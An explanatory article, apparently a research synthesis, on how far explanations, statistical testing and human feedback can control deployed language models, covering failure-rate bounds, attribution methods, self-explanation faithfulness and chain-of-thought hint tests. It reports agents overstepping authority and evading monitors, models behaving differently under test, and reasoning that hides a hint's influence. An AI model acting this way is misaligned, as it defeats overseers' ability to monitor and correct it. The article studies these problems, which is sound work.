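# Explanations and human feedback as controls on deployed generative AI: what they can and cannot guarantee

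## What does it mean to control the outputs of a deployed language model?

Two ways people try to control a deployed large language model are explanation, which is used to observe the model, and human feedback, which is used to correct it. A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer-service desks run on such models. A deployed model is a trained model that real users or other software are using. An explanation is any account, from the model or a separate tool, of why the model produced a particular output. In a feedback loop, people's reactions to the outputs change later outputs. Developers, regulators and users often assume that a system with both explanations and feedback stays under control.

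### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get a probability of 0.97, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. Software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws, and one unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer because every later draw depends on it.

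The same prompt can therefore give different answers, by design. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable, but in practice it often isn't. Horace He and colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

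The cause is rounding in computer arithmetic. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions inside the model. How busy the server is can therefore change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. When He and colleagues rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, and in a separate trial a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Gond, Kamath and colleagues give the same explanation in *LLM-42*, and warn that the simplest remedy, which is to stop varying the batches, severely cuts the amount of work a server can do.

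Repeatability makes a fault easier to investigate because the investigator can reproduce it, but it does not make the answers any better, since a repeatable model also repeats its mistakes. As long as models' answers vary between runs, a single answer is weak evidence about the next one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models the same prompts many times and counted harmful answers and failures to refuse. Even at temperature 0, about 5.5% of the answers failed in one of these ways. The estimated failure rate was near zero with few repeats and settled only after a moderate number of them, so a tester who asked each question once would have made the models look safer than they are in use.

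The probabilities come from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. Developers first pre-train a model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge. They then refine it in post-training, partly on chosen examples and partly by rewarding preferred outputs, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Next, they combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful text, and release the resulting system. After release, they gather users' reactions and adjust the system, often by training the model further. The weights stay fixed between those adjustments. A user who types a correction into a chat usually changes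 only the text that the model is continuing, so the next user gets the same model with the same fault.

### Two ways of losing control

People use "losing control" of an AI system to mean both reliability challenges and loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues list as separate kinds of malfunction.

A reliability failure is a wrong or unwanted answer. For example, a chatbot might give the wrong dose of a medicine, invent a court case, or supply instructions its developer wanted it to refuse. The damage can be serious, but usually a person reads the answer before anything happens and may catch the problem.

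The other kind concerns agents, which are models that act through tools. Surrounding software turns their outputs into commands, messages or payments, often without anyone reading them first. Control fails when an agent goes beyond what its operator authorised, for example when an agent assigned to tidy a folder also deletes the backups. Some researchers reserve the phrase "loss of control" for something more serious. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for systems that operate durably beyond effective human control, with irreversible consequences, "rather than merely fail". By that standard, an overstep that the operator notices and reverses is only a warning sign, but it is still a failure of control in the everyday sense, and the kind an operator is likely to meet first.

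The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the risk of losing control over the systems then known negligible. That judgement is now dated because developers give models far more to do. Huang and colleagues ran 13 recent models through 400 simulated cases, and counted a failure only when the agent completed a harmful objective and a second model, acting as monitor, did not notice. They also scored each model on three factors, using separate tests that take fewer resources to run: misaligned motives, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The product of the three scores correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, but the correlation fell to 0.57 at the level of single scenarios. The team built the scenarios and the score from the same list of traits, which makes agreement easier to get. A developer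 could use such a score to decide which model needs closer watching, but it does not guarantee an upper limit on how often any model will overstep. Huang and colleagues want a forecast because once loss of control in their sense is evident, it may be too late to prevent it.

### The claim and the chain behind it

Policy writing often presents explanation as the way to control AI. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, holds that explainability turns AI into "a tool that humans can control, oversee, and trust". Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, calls explainability a "structural necessity" for language models in high-stakes work. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) argues that explanations let users find errors such as invented facts. Developers are also expected to correct the problems users report, so the full claim is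 that systems that explain their outputs and respond to feedback will give fewer bad answers and overstep their authority less often.

The idea of using feedback as a control comes from engineering. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes how control engineers model safety as a loop between a system's decisions and its surroundings, such as between a self-driving car and nearby cyclists. A thermostat is a simple example of a feedback loop. It works because it measures the temperature it regulates, it reacts before the room gets cold, and the heater reliably produces heat. None of these conditions is guaranteed for a language model.

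Suppose a bank's chatbot tells customers they can cancel a transfer within 24 hours, when the limit is one hour. Four things have to happen for the bank to regain control.

1. Someone must observe the fault. The answer is fluent, and the customer has no particular reason to doubt it.
2. Someone must understand it. The cause might be an outdated document that the chatbot searched, a gap in its instructions, or something in the weights.
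3. Someone must act in time, which for this customer means within the hour.
4. The action must repair the fault without causing another. An instruction never to discuss cancellations would end the false answers, and would also leave a customer who has just paid a fraudster without help.

An explanation can contribute to observing and understanding only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually produced the output. Herrera warns that language models can give explanations that are plausible, meaning that readers find them convincing, but not faithful. If a plausible explanation named the wrong document, the bank's staff would fix the wrong thing. Feedback is relevant to action and repair, but a complaint only starts that work.

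The whole chain is less reliable than its individual steps. If each of the four steps independently succeeded nine times in ten, the chain would succeed about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). These numbers are invented, and real steps are probably not independent, since a fault that is hard to notice also tends to be hard to understand. Agents mainly make the third step harder, because an agent can delete a database in the time it takes a person to open the log. Even an excellent explanation of the deletion would not restore the data.

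### Proof, bound and record

How far people can rely on a control depends on the kind of assurance behind it, and the strongest kind is a proof. For example, if a filter discards any answer containing a particular card number in digits, a programmer can prove that those digits never reach a user, whatever the model produces, provided every answer passes through the filter and the filter runs correctly. The proof does not cover the same number spelled out in words. Proofs about language models tend to cover similarly narrow properties.

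A statistical bound is weaker than a proof and usually broader. It gives an upper limit on how often failures occur, at a stated level of confidence, assuming the test cases resemble future cases. Both are guarantees, meaning claims about future outputs that hold whenever their assumptions hold (for the bound, at the stated confidence). The techniques in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), such as withholding an answer when a risk score is high, mostly aim at statistical guarantees for running systems.

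Eighteen months without a serious complaint, for example, may be good evidence, but it is not a guarantee. No definite claim about future outputs follows from such a record until someone states how many outputs it covers, how failures would have been noticed, and why the future should resemble the past. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of early drug approvals, which treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators came to require trials large enough to detect the harm in question.

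### What a test with no failures is worth

Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 requests drawn independently from the same source and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and smaller when p is higher. So 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n requests with no failures, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p for small p. Medical researchers know this as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule to them, but also warns against concluding from zero observed events that a treatment does no harm.

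A failure rate of 0.1% can still produce many failures on a popular service. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives expected failures as the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate per query. At a million outputs a day, the clean test is consistent with anything from zero to 1,000 failures a day. The table applies the same arithmetic to other test sizes. The smallest, 520, is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests.

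| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a million outputs | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 outputs passes with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 | under 0.01% |

Kaur argues against reading such figures as proof that safety tests are worthless. If a fault occurs once in 100 outputs, 299 requests are enough to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Tests of ordinary size do well against common faults. Their weakness is with rare ones: a model that fails once in 10,000 outputs passes a 520-request test about 95% of the time. Getting the bound down to one failure a day at a million outputs would take three million clean trials. Some researchers have gone a good part of the way. *Measuring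 Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used an evaluation size of one million on school arithmetic problems, and where a model made no errors the upper bound was still 0.00053%, or about five failures a day at the same volume. (The rule of three would give three a day. The larger number matches a confidence level of 99.5% in place of 95%.)

All this assumes that trials are independent, which they rarely are in test sets. Writers produce many requests from one template, so a model that handles one will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 requests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The developer's 3,000 trials are then equivalent to roughly 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 0.34%. Kaur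 treats the correction as a first approximation, but correlation of this kind clearly raises the bound.

The more basic assumption is that users make the same kinds of requests as the testers. If a model fails only on requests in Portuguese and the test is entirely in English, the model will pass all 3,000 trials and then fail most users in Brazil. The bound covers only requests like those in the test, so limiting failures in use requires a further assumption about how users' requests relate to the test requests. That assumption can be mild. For example, if no kind of request is more than ten times as common among users as in the test, the bound grows at most tenfold, to 1%. But someone has to know that this condition holds, and the evidence on public test sets is discouraging. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were about three times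 as similar to one another as to the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use. Test prompts might resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

Even matching the topics may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and a model that behaves differently under test can pass 3,000 trials and then fail on requests of the same kind. The bound also applies only to the model that was tested, so a developer who retrains a model in response to users' complaints has to run the trials again.

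## What kinds of explanation can be given for a model's output?

A failure rate describes a model over many requests, but correcting one answer requires knowing where that answer came from. Suppose a bank's language model reads a loan application and advises refusing it. The loan officer could ask for a score showing how much each part of the application influenced the advice, the documents behind the advice, the training examples that shaped it, or the model's own account of its reasons. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, call an explanation of a single output "local", to distinguish it from an account of how the whole model works.

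### Scores for each part of the input

An attribution method gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Many of these methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. In the loan case, the words of the application are the members, and the model's probability of answering "refuse" is the amount divided among them.

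The method needs the application and a way to run the model repeatedly with some words blanked out. Let v(S) be the probability of "refuse" when only the words in the set S are visible. For an input of n words, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The second bracket is the change in the probability when word i joins the set. The first bracket is a weight, chosen so that the score equals the average change over all the orders in which the words could appear.

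Take an application that consists of the two words "barely solvent", with these invented probabilities:

| Visible words | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| none | 40% |
| "barely" | 50% |
| "solvent" | 10% |
| "barely solvent" | 80% |

"Barely" raises the probability of refusal by 10 points if it is added first (from 40% to 50%) and by 70 if it is added second (from 10% to 80%), so its score is the average, +40. "Solvent" lowers the probability by 30 points if it is added first and raises it by 30 if it is added second, so its score is zero. The scores add up to 40 points, the difference between the probability for the full phrase (80%) and for a blank (40%). Blanking out only "solvent" would cut the probability of refusal from 80% to 50%, but the loan officer might conclude from its zero score that the word made no difference.

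The number of sets doubles with every extra word and passes a million at twenty words, so software estimates the scores from a sample of sets. A related method called LIME doesn't use sets. It fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on slightly altered copies of the input, and looks for the formula with the lowest total of misfit and complexity. Either method shows the officer which words were influential, but not why they were or whether they should have been. The scores can also change depending on what replaces a hidden word, and there is no single right replacement.

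### Cited sources

Many deployed systems search a collection of documents before answering, paste the passages they find into the model's input, and instruct the model to cite them. The loan officer then gets advice with links, perhaps to the applicant's credit report and the clause of the bank's lending policy that limits debt to 40% of income. The officer can open the policy, confirm the limit, and check whether the applicant exceeds it.

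*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) counts references that a user can follow and verify as "true explanations", because they rely on authorities separate from the model. Such references are useful for checking whether the advice is right, but they are weaker evidence of why the model gave it. The search program's log shows which passages the model received, but the link between a sentence and a passage is often just text the model generated. A model could cite the debt limit when it had advised refusal because of the applicant's address. To find out, the bank would have to remove the debt-limit clause from the input and run the model again. If the model still advised refusal, the clause was not needed to produce that advice, even if it supports refusal.

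### Examples from the training data

Training-data attribution traces an output back to the examples that the model learned from. It needs the output, the model's weights and the training data. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it and record how much the probability of "refuse" changes. Repeating that for billions of examples would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect instead. They calculate how emphasizing an example slightly more or less in training would have shifted the weights, and how the shifted weights would have changed the output.

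The result is a ranked list of texts. For the refused loan, it might include old lending decisions and forum posts about bankruptcy. If the old decisions came from a branch with a history of discrimination, the bank would have good reason to investigate. But the list does not show why those decisions mattered, and an answer may depend only slightly on each of thousands of examples. A bank that rents its model from a developer usually cannot see the training data. Searching the data for texts that resemble the application takes much less computation, but a text can resemble the application without having influenced the answer.

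### The model's own account

The officer can also ask the model why it advised refusal. The model generates its reply from the conversation so far and the new question, in the same way as it generates any other text. The reply might be a clear paragraph about the applicant's debts.

Sarkar argues that such a reply is no explanation at all. When a model has produced an output and a user asks for the reasons, the reply is another run of the model, which draws likely tokens to satisfy the new request. A real account of the process would have to refer to the training data, the weights or the activations (the numbers that the model computes internally) that produced the output. The model cannot consult a record of these when it writes its reply, so in Sarkar's view the reply could not reflect them. Asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt does not help, because the reasons are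 still generated text. Sarkar proposes calling these replies "exoplanations", since they stand outside the process they claim to describe. (Chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer, is a different case because the answer can depend on it.)

Sarkar's main example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyers asked whether the cases were real, not why ChatGPT had produced them, but they still made the mistake Sarkar describes of treating a second output as a check on the first.

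The argument shows that nothing in the procedure forces the account to match the computation, but the claim that a match is impossible in principle is too strong. The model uses the same weights to produce the advice and the account, and it processes the same application both times. If those weights make debt count heavily towards refusal, they may also make "debt" a likely word in an account of a refusal. Such a match requires no introspection, and researchers can test for it.

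### Faithful and plausible explanations

Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but they have to compare it with the model's behaviour to find out whether it is faithful, meaning that it names the real causes of the output. Suppose a model advises an officer to refuse an application and gives the applicant's debts as the reason. If the model still advises refusal when the debts are halved, but switches to approval when only the postcode is changed, its explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

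A model's explanation can sound reasonable and still lead people to mispredict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers presented the model with a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Someone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

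An explanation can also be faithful and hard to guess. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing a function that returned a random number. The model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the error appeared in one of 30 responses. The model had evidently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic. Few programmers would think of that reason first, but once they know it, they know how to prevent the error.

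Polishing an explanation tends to add more plausibility than information. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model used attribution scores, put into words, to predict another model's answers to changed questions. Plain templates that pointed to the most important sentence helped the judge substantially, but it gained very little when a language model rewrote the top-scoring evidence as fluent prose.

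### Do self-explanations predict what a model will do?

Most of the recent tests measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to changed inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers yes to "do dolphins swim?" because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect the model to answer yes when asked whether starfish swim. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

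Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of these tests described here. They took seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and turned each record into a yes-or-no question. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five other models then tried to predict each model's answer to a similar record, one that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers scored the explanations by the share of the possible improvement that they delivered:

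NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the increase in predictors' accuracy when they see explanations, divided by their error rate without them. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of records, every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 36.5%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that self-explanations are more than plausible text, since a stronger model should be at least as good at writing plausible text.

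In the same tests, some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and between 6% and 9% for most of the larger ones, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In the income questions, changes to sex or race made no noticeable difference to the rate, while changes to education raised it by about 40%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the details that matter most to the task. This is some reassurance for a bank worried about hidden discrimination, but it comes from particular datasets and does not show that any particular model is free of such discrimination.

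*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) extends the result to human readers. Explanations helped both people and judge models predict a model's answers, partly by making them less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. How much the explanations helped depended on who was judging and how the researchers changed the questions, so a single figure for "the faithfulness of self-explanations" would mean little.

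Others doubt that tests of this type suit self-explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers worse, and that researchers should not treat one run as definitive when outputs vary between runs. In the results above, each of the 18 models answered each distinct question only once, so some of the apparently misleading explanations may belong to cases where the model would have answered differently on another run. This should do little to reassure a bank, because its staff also see only one answer.

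Yes-or-no questions about tidy records, which resemble loan decisions fairly closely, are a small part of what people ask language models to do. Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behaviour in real conversations, sampling 30 responses to each prompt and editing the prompts to find out what caused the behaviour. After they trained models on the results, the models became substantially better at predicting whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompt not used in training. Training models to explain their behaviour in open-ended terms gave weaker and mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues say that none of this implies that the models have privileged access to their internal states.

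A loan officer could apply a stricter test, similar to one in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). The officer would ask the model for a small change to the application that would reverse its advice, make that change, and see whether the advice reverses. A reversal confirms the model's explanation for that one edit. The published gains are averages over thousands of questions, so they guarantee nothing about any individual explanation.

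### What attribution scores cannot settle

Sarkar contrasts self-explanations with Shapley values and LIME, which software computes from the model's actual behaviour. Even these scores can fail to answer a person's question. A refused applicant, for example, typically wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that some standard methods can do no better than guessing at such questions.

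The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds together separate effects of the parts of its input, each part gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP, the most widely used method based on Shapley values, has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients.

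The problem arises even when a model uses only one input, such as income. Suppose the model gives this applicant a 60% probability of refusal and gives past applicants 40% on average. Completeness then fixes the score for income at +20 points, the difference between the two. Two models can both meet these conditions but respond in opposite ways to a slightly higher income, one lowering the probability of refusal and the other raising it. Income scores +20 in both, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether to seek a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs also exist for models with many inputs, because one can adjust a model's behaviour on inputs far from the applicant's until the score takes any desired value.

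The result applies to any test that uses only the scores to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour. The test's sensitivity is how reliably it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is how reliably it rules the behaviour out when it is absent. In the worst case over the possible models, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 50% on both.

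The proof assumes that the possible models include these awkward pairs, as neural networks in general do. Purely linear models do not include them, and the scores work well there. The proof also assumes inputs that vary continuously, such as income, although the researchers say that the argument extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. The limit concerns the worst case, so the scores might still be informative for a particular bank's model. The researchers also trained small networks on eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. None of these networks was a language model, so the experiments are only suggestive for the loan adviser.

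As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the input and running the model again. If L is a cap on how steeply the output can change, δ the range of input values to search and ε the size of change worth detecting, then n runs at random points detect a dependence with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ and give no false alarms. For L = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, five runs detect the dependence 92% of the time. Passing 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs when searching ten inputs at once. This guarantee depends on the cap, which a bank would struggle to establish for a language model that reads free text. Testing one specific change that an applicant has in mind requires far less, because the bank can edit the application and run it again, several times if the answers vary.

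### Must a simple explanation be wrong somewhere?

Repeated runs can reveal a great deal about a model, but people need the findings in a form short enough to use. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves a limit on any such summary. Rao treats the model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. A function's complexity here is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

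An explanation that is simpler than the model, meaning that it can be computed by a shorter program, must disagree with the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model's outputs. The model would then have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is a contradiction.

The proof is sound, but a disagreement on one input may not matter. A rule such as "refuse when debts exceed 40% of income" could match the model on every application the bank will ever receive and differ only on one that lists a negative age. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on AI assurance, makes this point about a system that reads retinal scans, where the explanation and the model might disagree only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. The essay adds that the inputs can shift, for example when a hospital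 serves a new group of patients or when an attacker looks for cases where the two disagree.

Rao concludes more broadly, and the essay repeats, that regulation cannot secure unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. The proof does not support this. Its lower bound on the error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which does not grow with the model's complexity, and the bound applies to the single worst input, however rare. Rao also claims that any simpler explanation must have some average error over the inputs in use, which is not always true. If the bank only ever received one application, the rule "always refuse" would match the model perfectly, no matter how complex the model was.

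The bank has to measure how often a simple rule and the model disagree on real applications. If they agree on all 3,000 applications in an independent sample, the statistical rule of three puts the rate of disagreement below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that future applications resemble those in the sample. This result would indicate how well the rule predicts the model's advice, but not that the model uses the rule, since a different process could give the same answers.

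### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further than Rao and argues that the abilities that make language models valuable are the ones that rules cannot capture. The argument is a proof by contradiction. If someone could fully explain a language model, in the sense of writing human-readable rules that describe its behaviour on all inputs, those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. But expert systems have proved much less capable than language models, so no such set of rules exists.

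Cheng's argument uses "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng equates the full set of rules with an expert system, the term covers rules of any length, but the historical evidence concerns systems that people wrote by hand. Their failure shows that specialists and programmers could not write down enough rules, not that the rules do not exist. For a language model, they do exist. Its vocabulary and input length are limited, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and a list giving the probability of every next token for each input would describe the model completely. A person could read any line of the list, but it would be too long to read in full. Cheng comes close to conceding this when saying that a "sufficiently thick manual" could describe a master butcher's skill in theory but not in practice.

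Probably no set of rules that a person could use covers everything a language model does, but such rules can describe some of its valuable abilities. For example, adding up an applicant's debts correctly and comparing the total with a limit is valuable to a bank, and a short rule describes it. A loan officer can also learn why the model refused one application without a complete theory of the model, just as a doctor can find the cause of a fever without a complete theory of the body.

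Cheng also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model cannot fully explain itself. The theorem is about which arithmetical statements a formal system can prove. It does not prevent a system from containing a description of itself. Some short programs, for example, print their own source code.

Cheng argues that trusting a model's internal workings is unsafe, and so advises using permissions to limit what it can do. This advice does not depend on the thesis about value. A bank can let the model recommend refusals but allow only its staff to refuse, and this limit would hold whether or not anyone could explain the recommendations.

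## Does a model's written reasoning show what produced its answer?

A model's chain of thought can affect its answer, unlike an account that the model gives afterwards. A model that advises on loans might write "debts are 46% of income, the limit is 40%" and then "refuse". The sentence about debts is part of the model's input when it computes the word "refuse", so the advice might have been different if that sentence had said 36%.

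On hard tasks, a model may have to write down its working. Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argue this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. One pass can do many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence. To do more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back on the next pass. Severe harms such as sophisticated cyberattacks would probably require long planning, so some of the plan should appear in the text.

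Korbak and colleagues call the chance to read such plans fragile because it depends on models continuing to need written reasoning and to write it in language people understand. The argument also covers only the reasoning a model must write out. A model may not need to write any for an easy question, and what it writes for a hard one can leave out something that influenced the answer.

### The hint test

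Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning includes the real causes of its answer by planting a cause and then looking for it in the text.

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. They keep the case only if the model now answers D.
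4. They read the reasoning behind the new answer and check whether it admits that the hint played a part.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the reasoning cites the hint. If 200 answers switch and the reasoning cites the hint for 50 of them, the rate is 25%. The experimenters don't have to look inside the model, because they already know one cause of the switch.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They found that models followed cues such as an expert's supposed opinion without mentioning them, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test in 2025 to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign that reasoning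 is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same option before, and an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

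Acknowledgment rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged following a hint presented as their own earlier answer in only 35.5% of cases. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness rate therefore depends heavily on which hints the researchers chose.

The measured rate also depends on how responses are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the resulting rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. A ten-point difference between two published rates may therefore come entirely from how each team decided what counts as acknowledging an influence. Chance also adds some error. If a model would have changed its answer from B to D on a second attempt anyway, there was no influence for its reasoning to mention, but the test still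 marks it as unfaithful.

### Admitted in the reasoning, missing from the answer

A bank might show its loan officers a model's advice without its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) provides evidence, from the same 12 models, of what those officers would miss. In 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested, Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

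| Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the visible answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| yes | no | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| no | yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| no | no | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, signs of the hint appeared only in the reasoning. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest faithfulness rate in the other study. None of the 819 visible answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a hint word.

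*Lie to Me* describes models as suppressing what they recognise, which is a stronger claim than the counts support. A short answer leaves out most of what is in several thousand tokens of working, even when there is no reason to hide it. Young's later paper proposes a milder explanation: training that rewards only correct answers may teach models to leave the hint out of the answer while keeping it in the working, where it is useful.

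The word search probably overstates how often the reasoning acknowledges a hint's influence. For some hints it counted words such as "source" and "sequence", which a model may use in answering a physics or genetics question regardless of the hint. Such accidental matches are more likely in long texts. The reasoning can also mention the professor without acknowledging that the professor changed the answer. With the professor's hint, the word search found some mention in 97.6% of cases, whereas a language model that judged the full reasoning found an acknowledgment in only 53.9%.

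The way Young chose the cases is also a problem. The later paper counts a model as influenced if its answer matches the hint and not the correct option, even if the model would have picked the same wrong option without the hint. The gap between reasoning and answer is too large for these problems to fully explain, but 55.4% is a rough figure.

### Can reasoning be faithful if it omits the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread over so many internal values that any readable account has to leave most of it out. Reasoning that doesn't mention the professor may still describe other real steps towards the answer.

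They first reproduced the usual result on three fairly small models, where the hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful for every dataset and type of hint. Then, in the cases labelled unfaithful, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the text. It changed in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In another test, they made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least half of the cases they could evaluate contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

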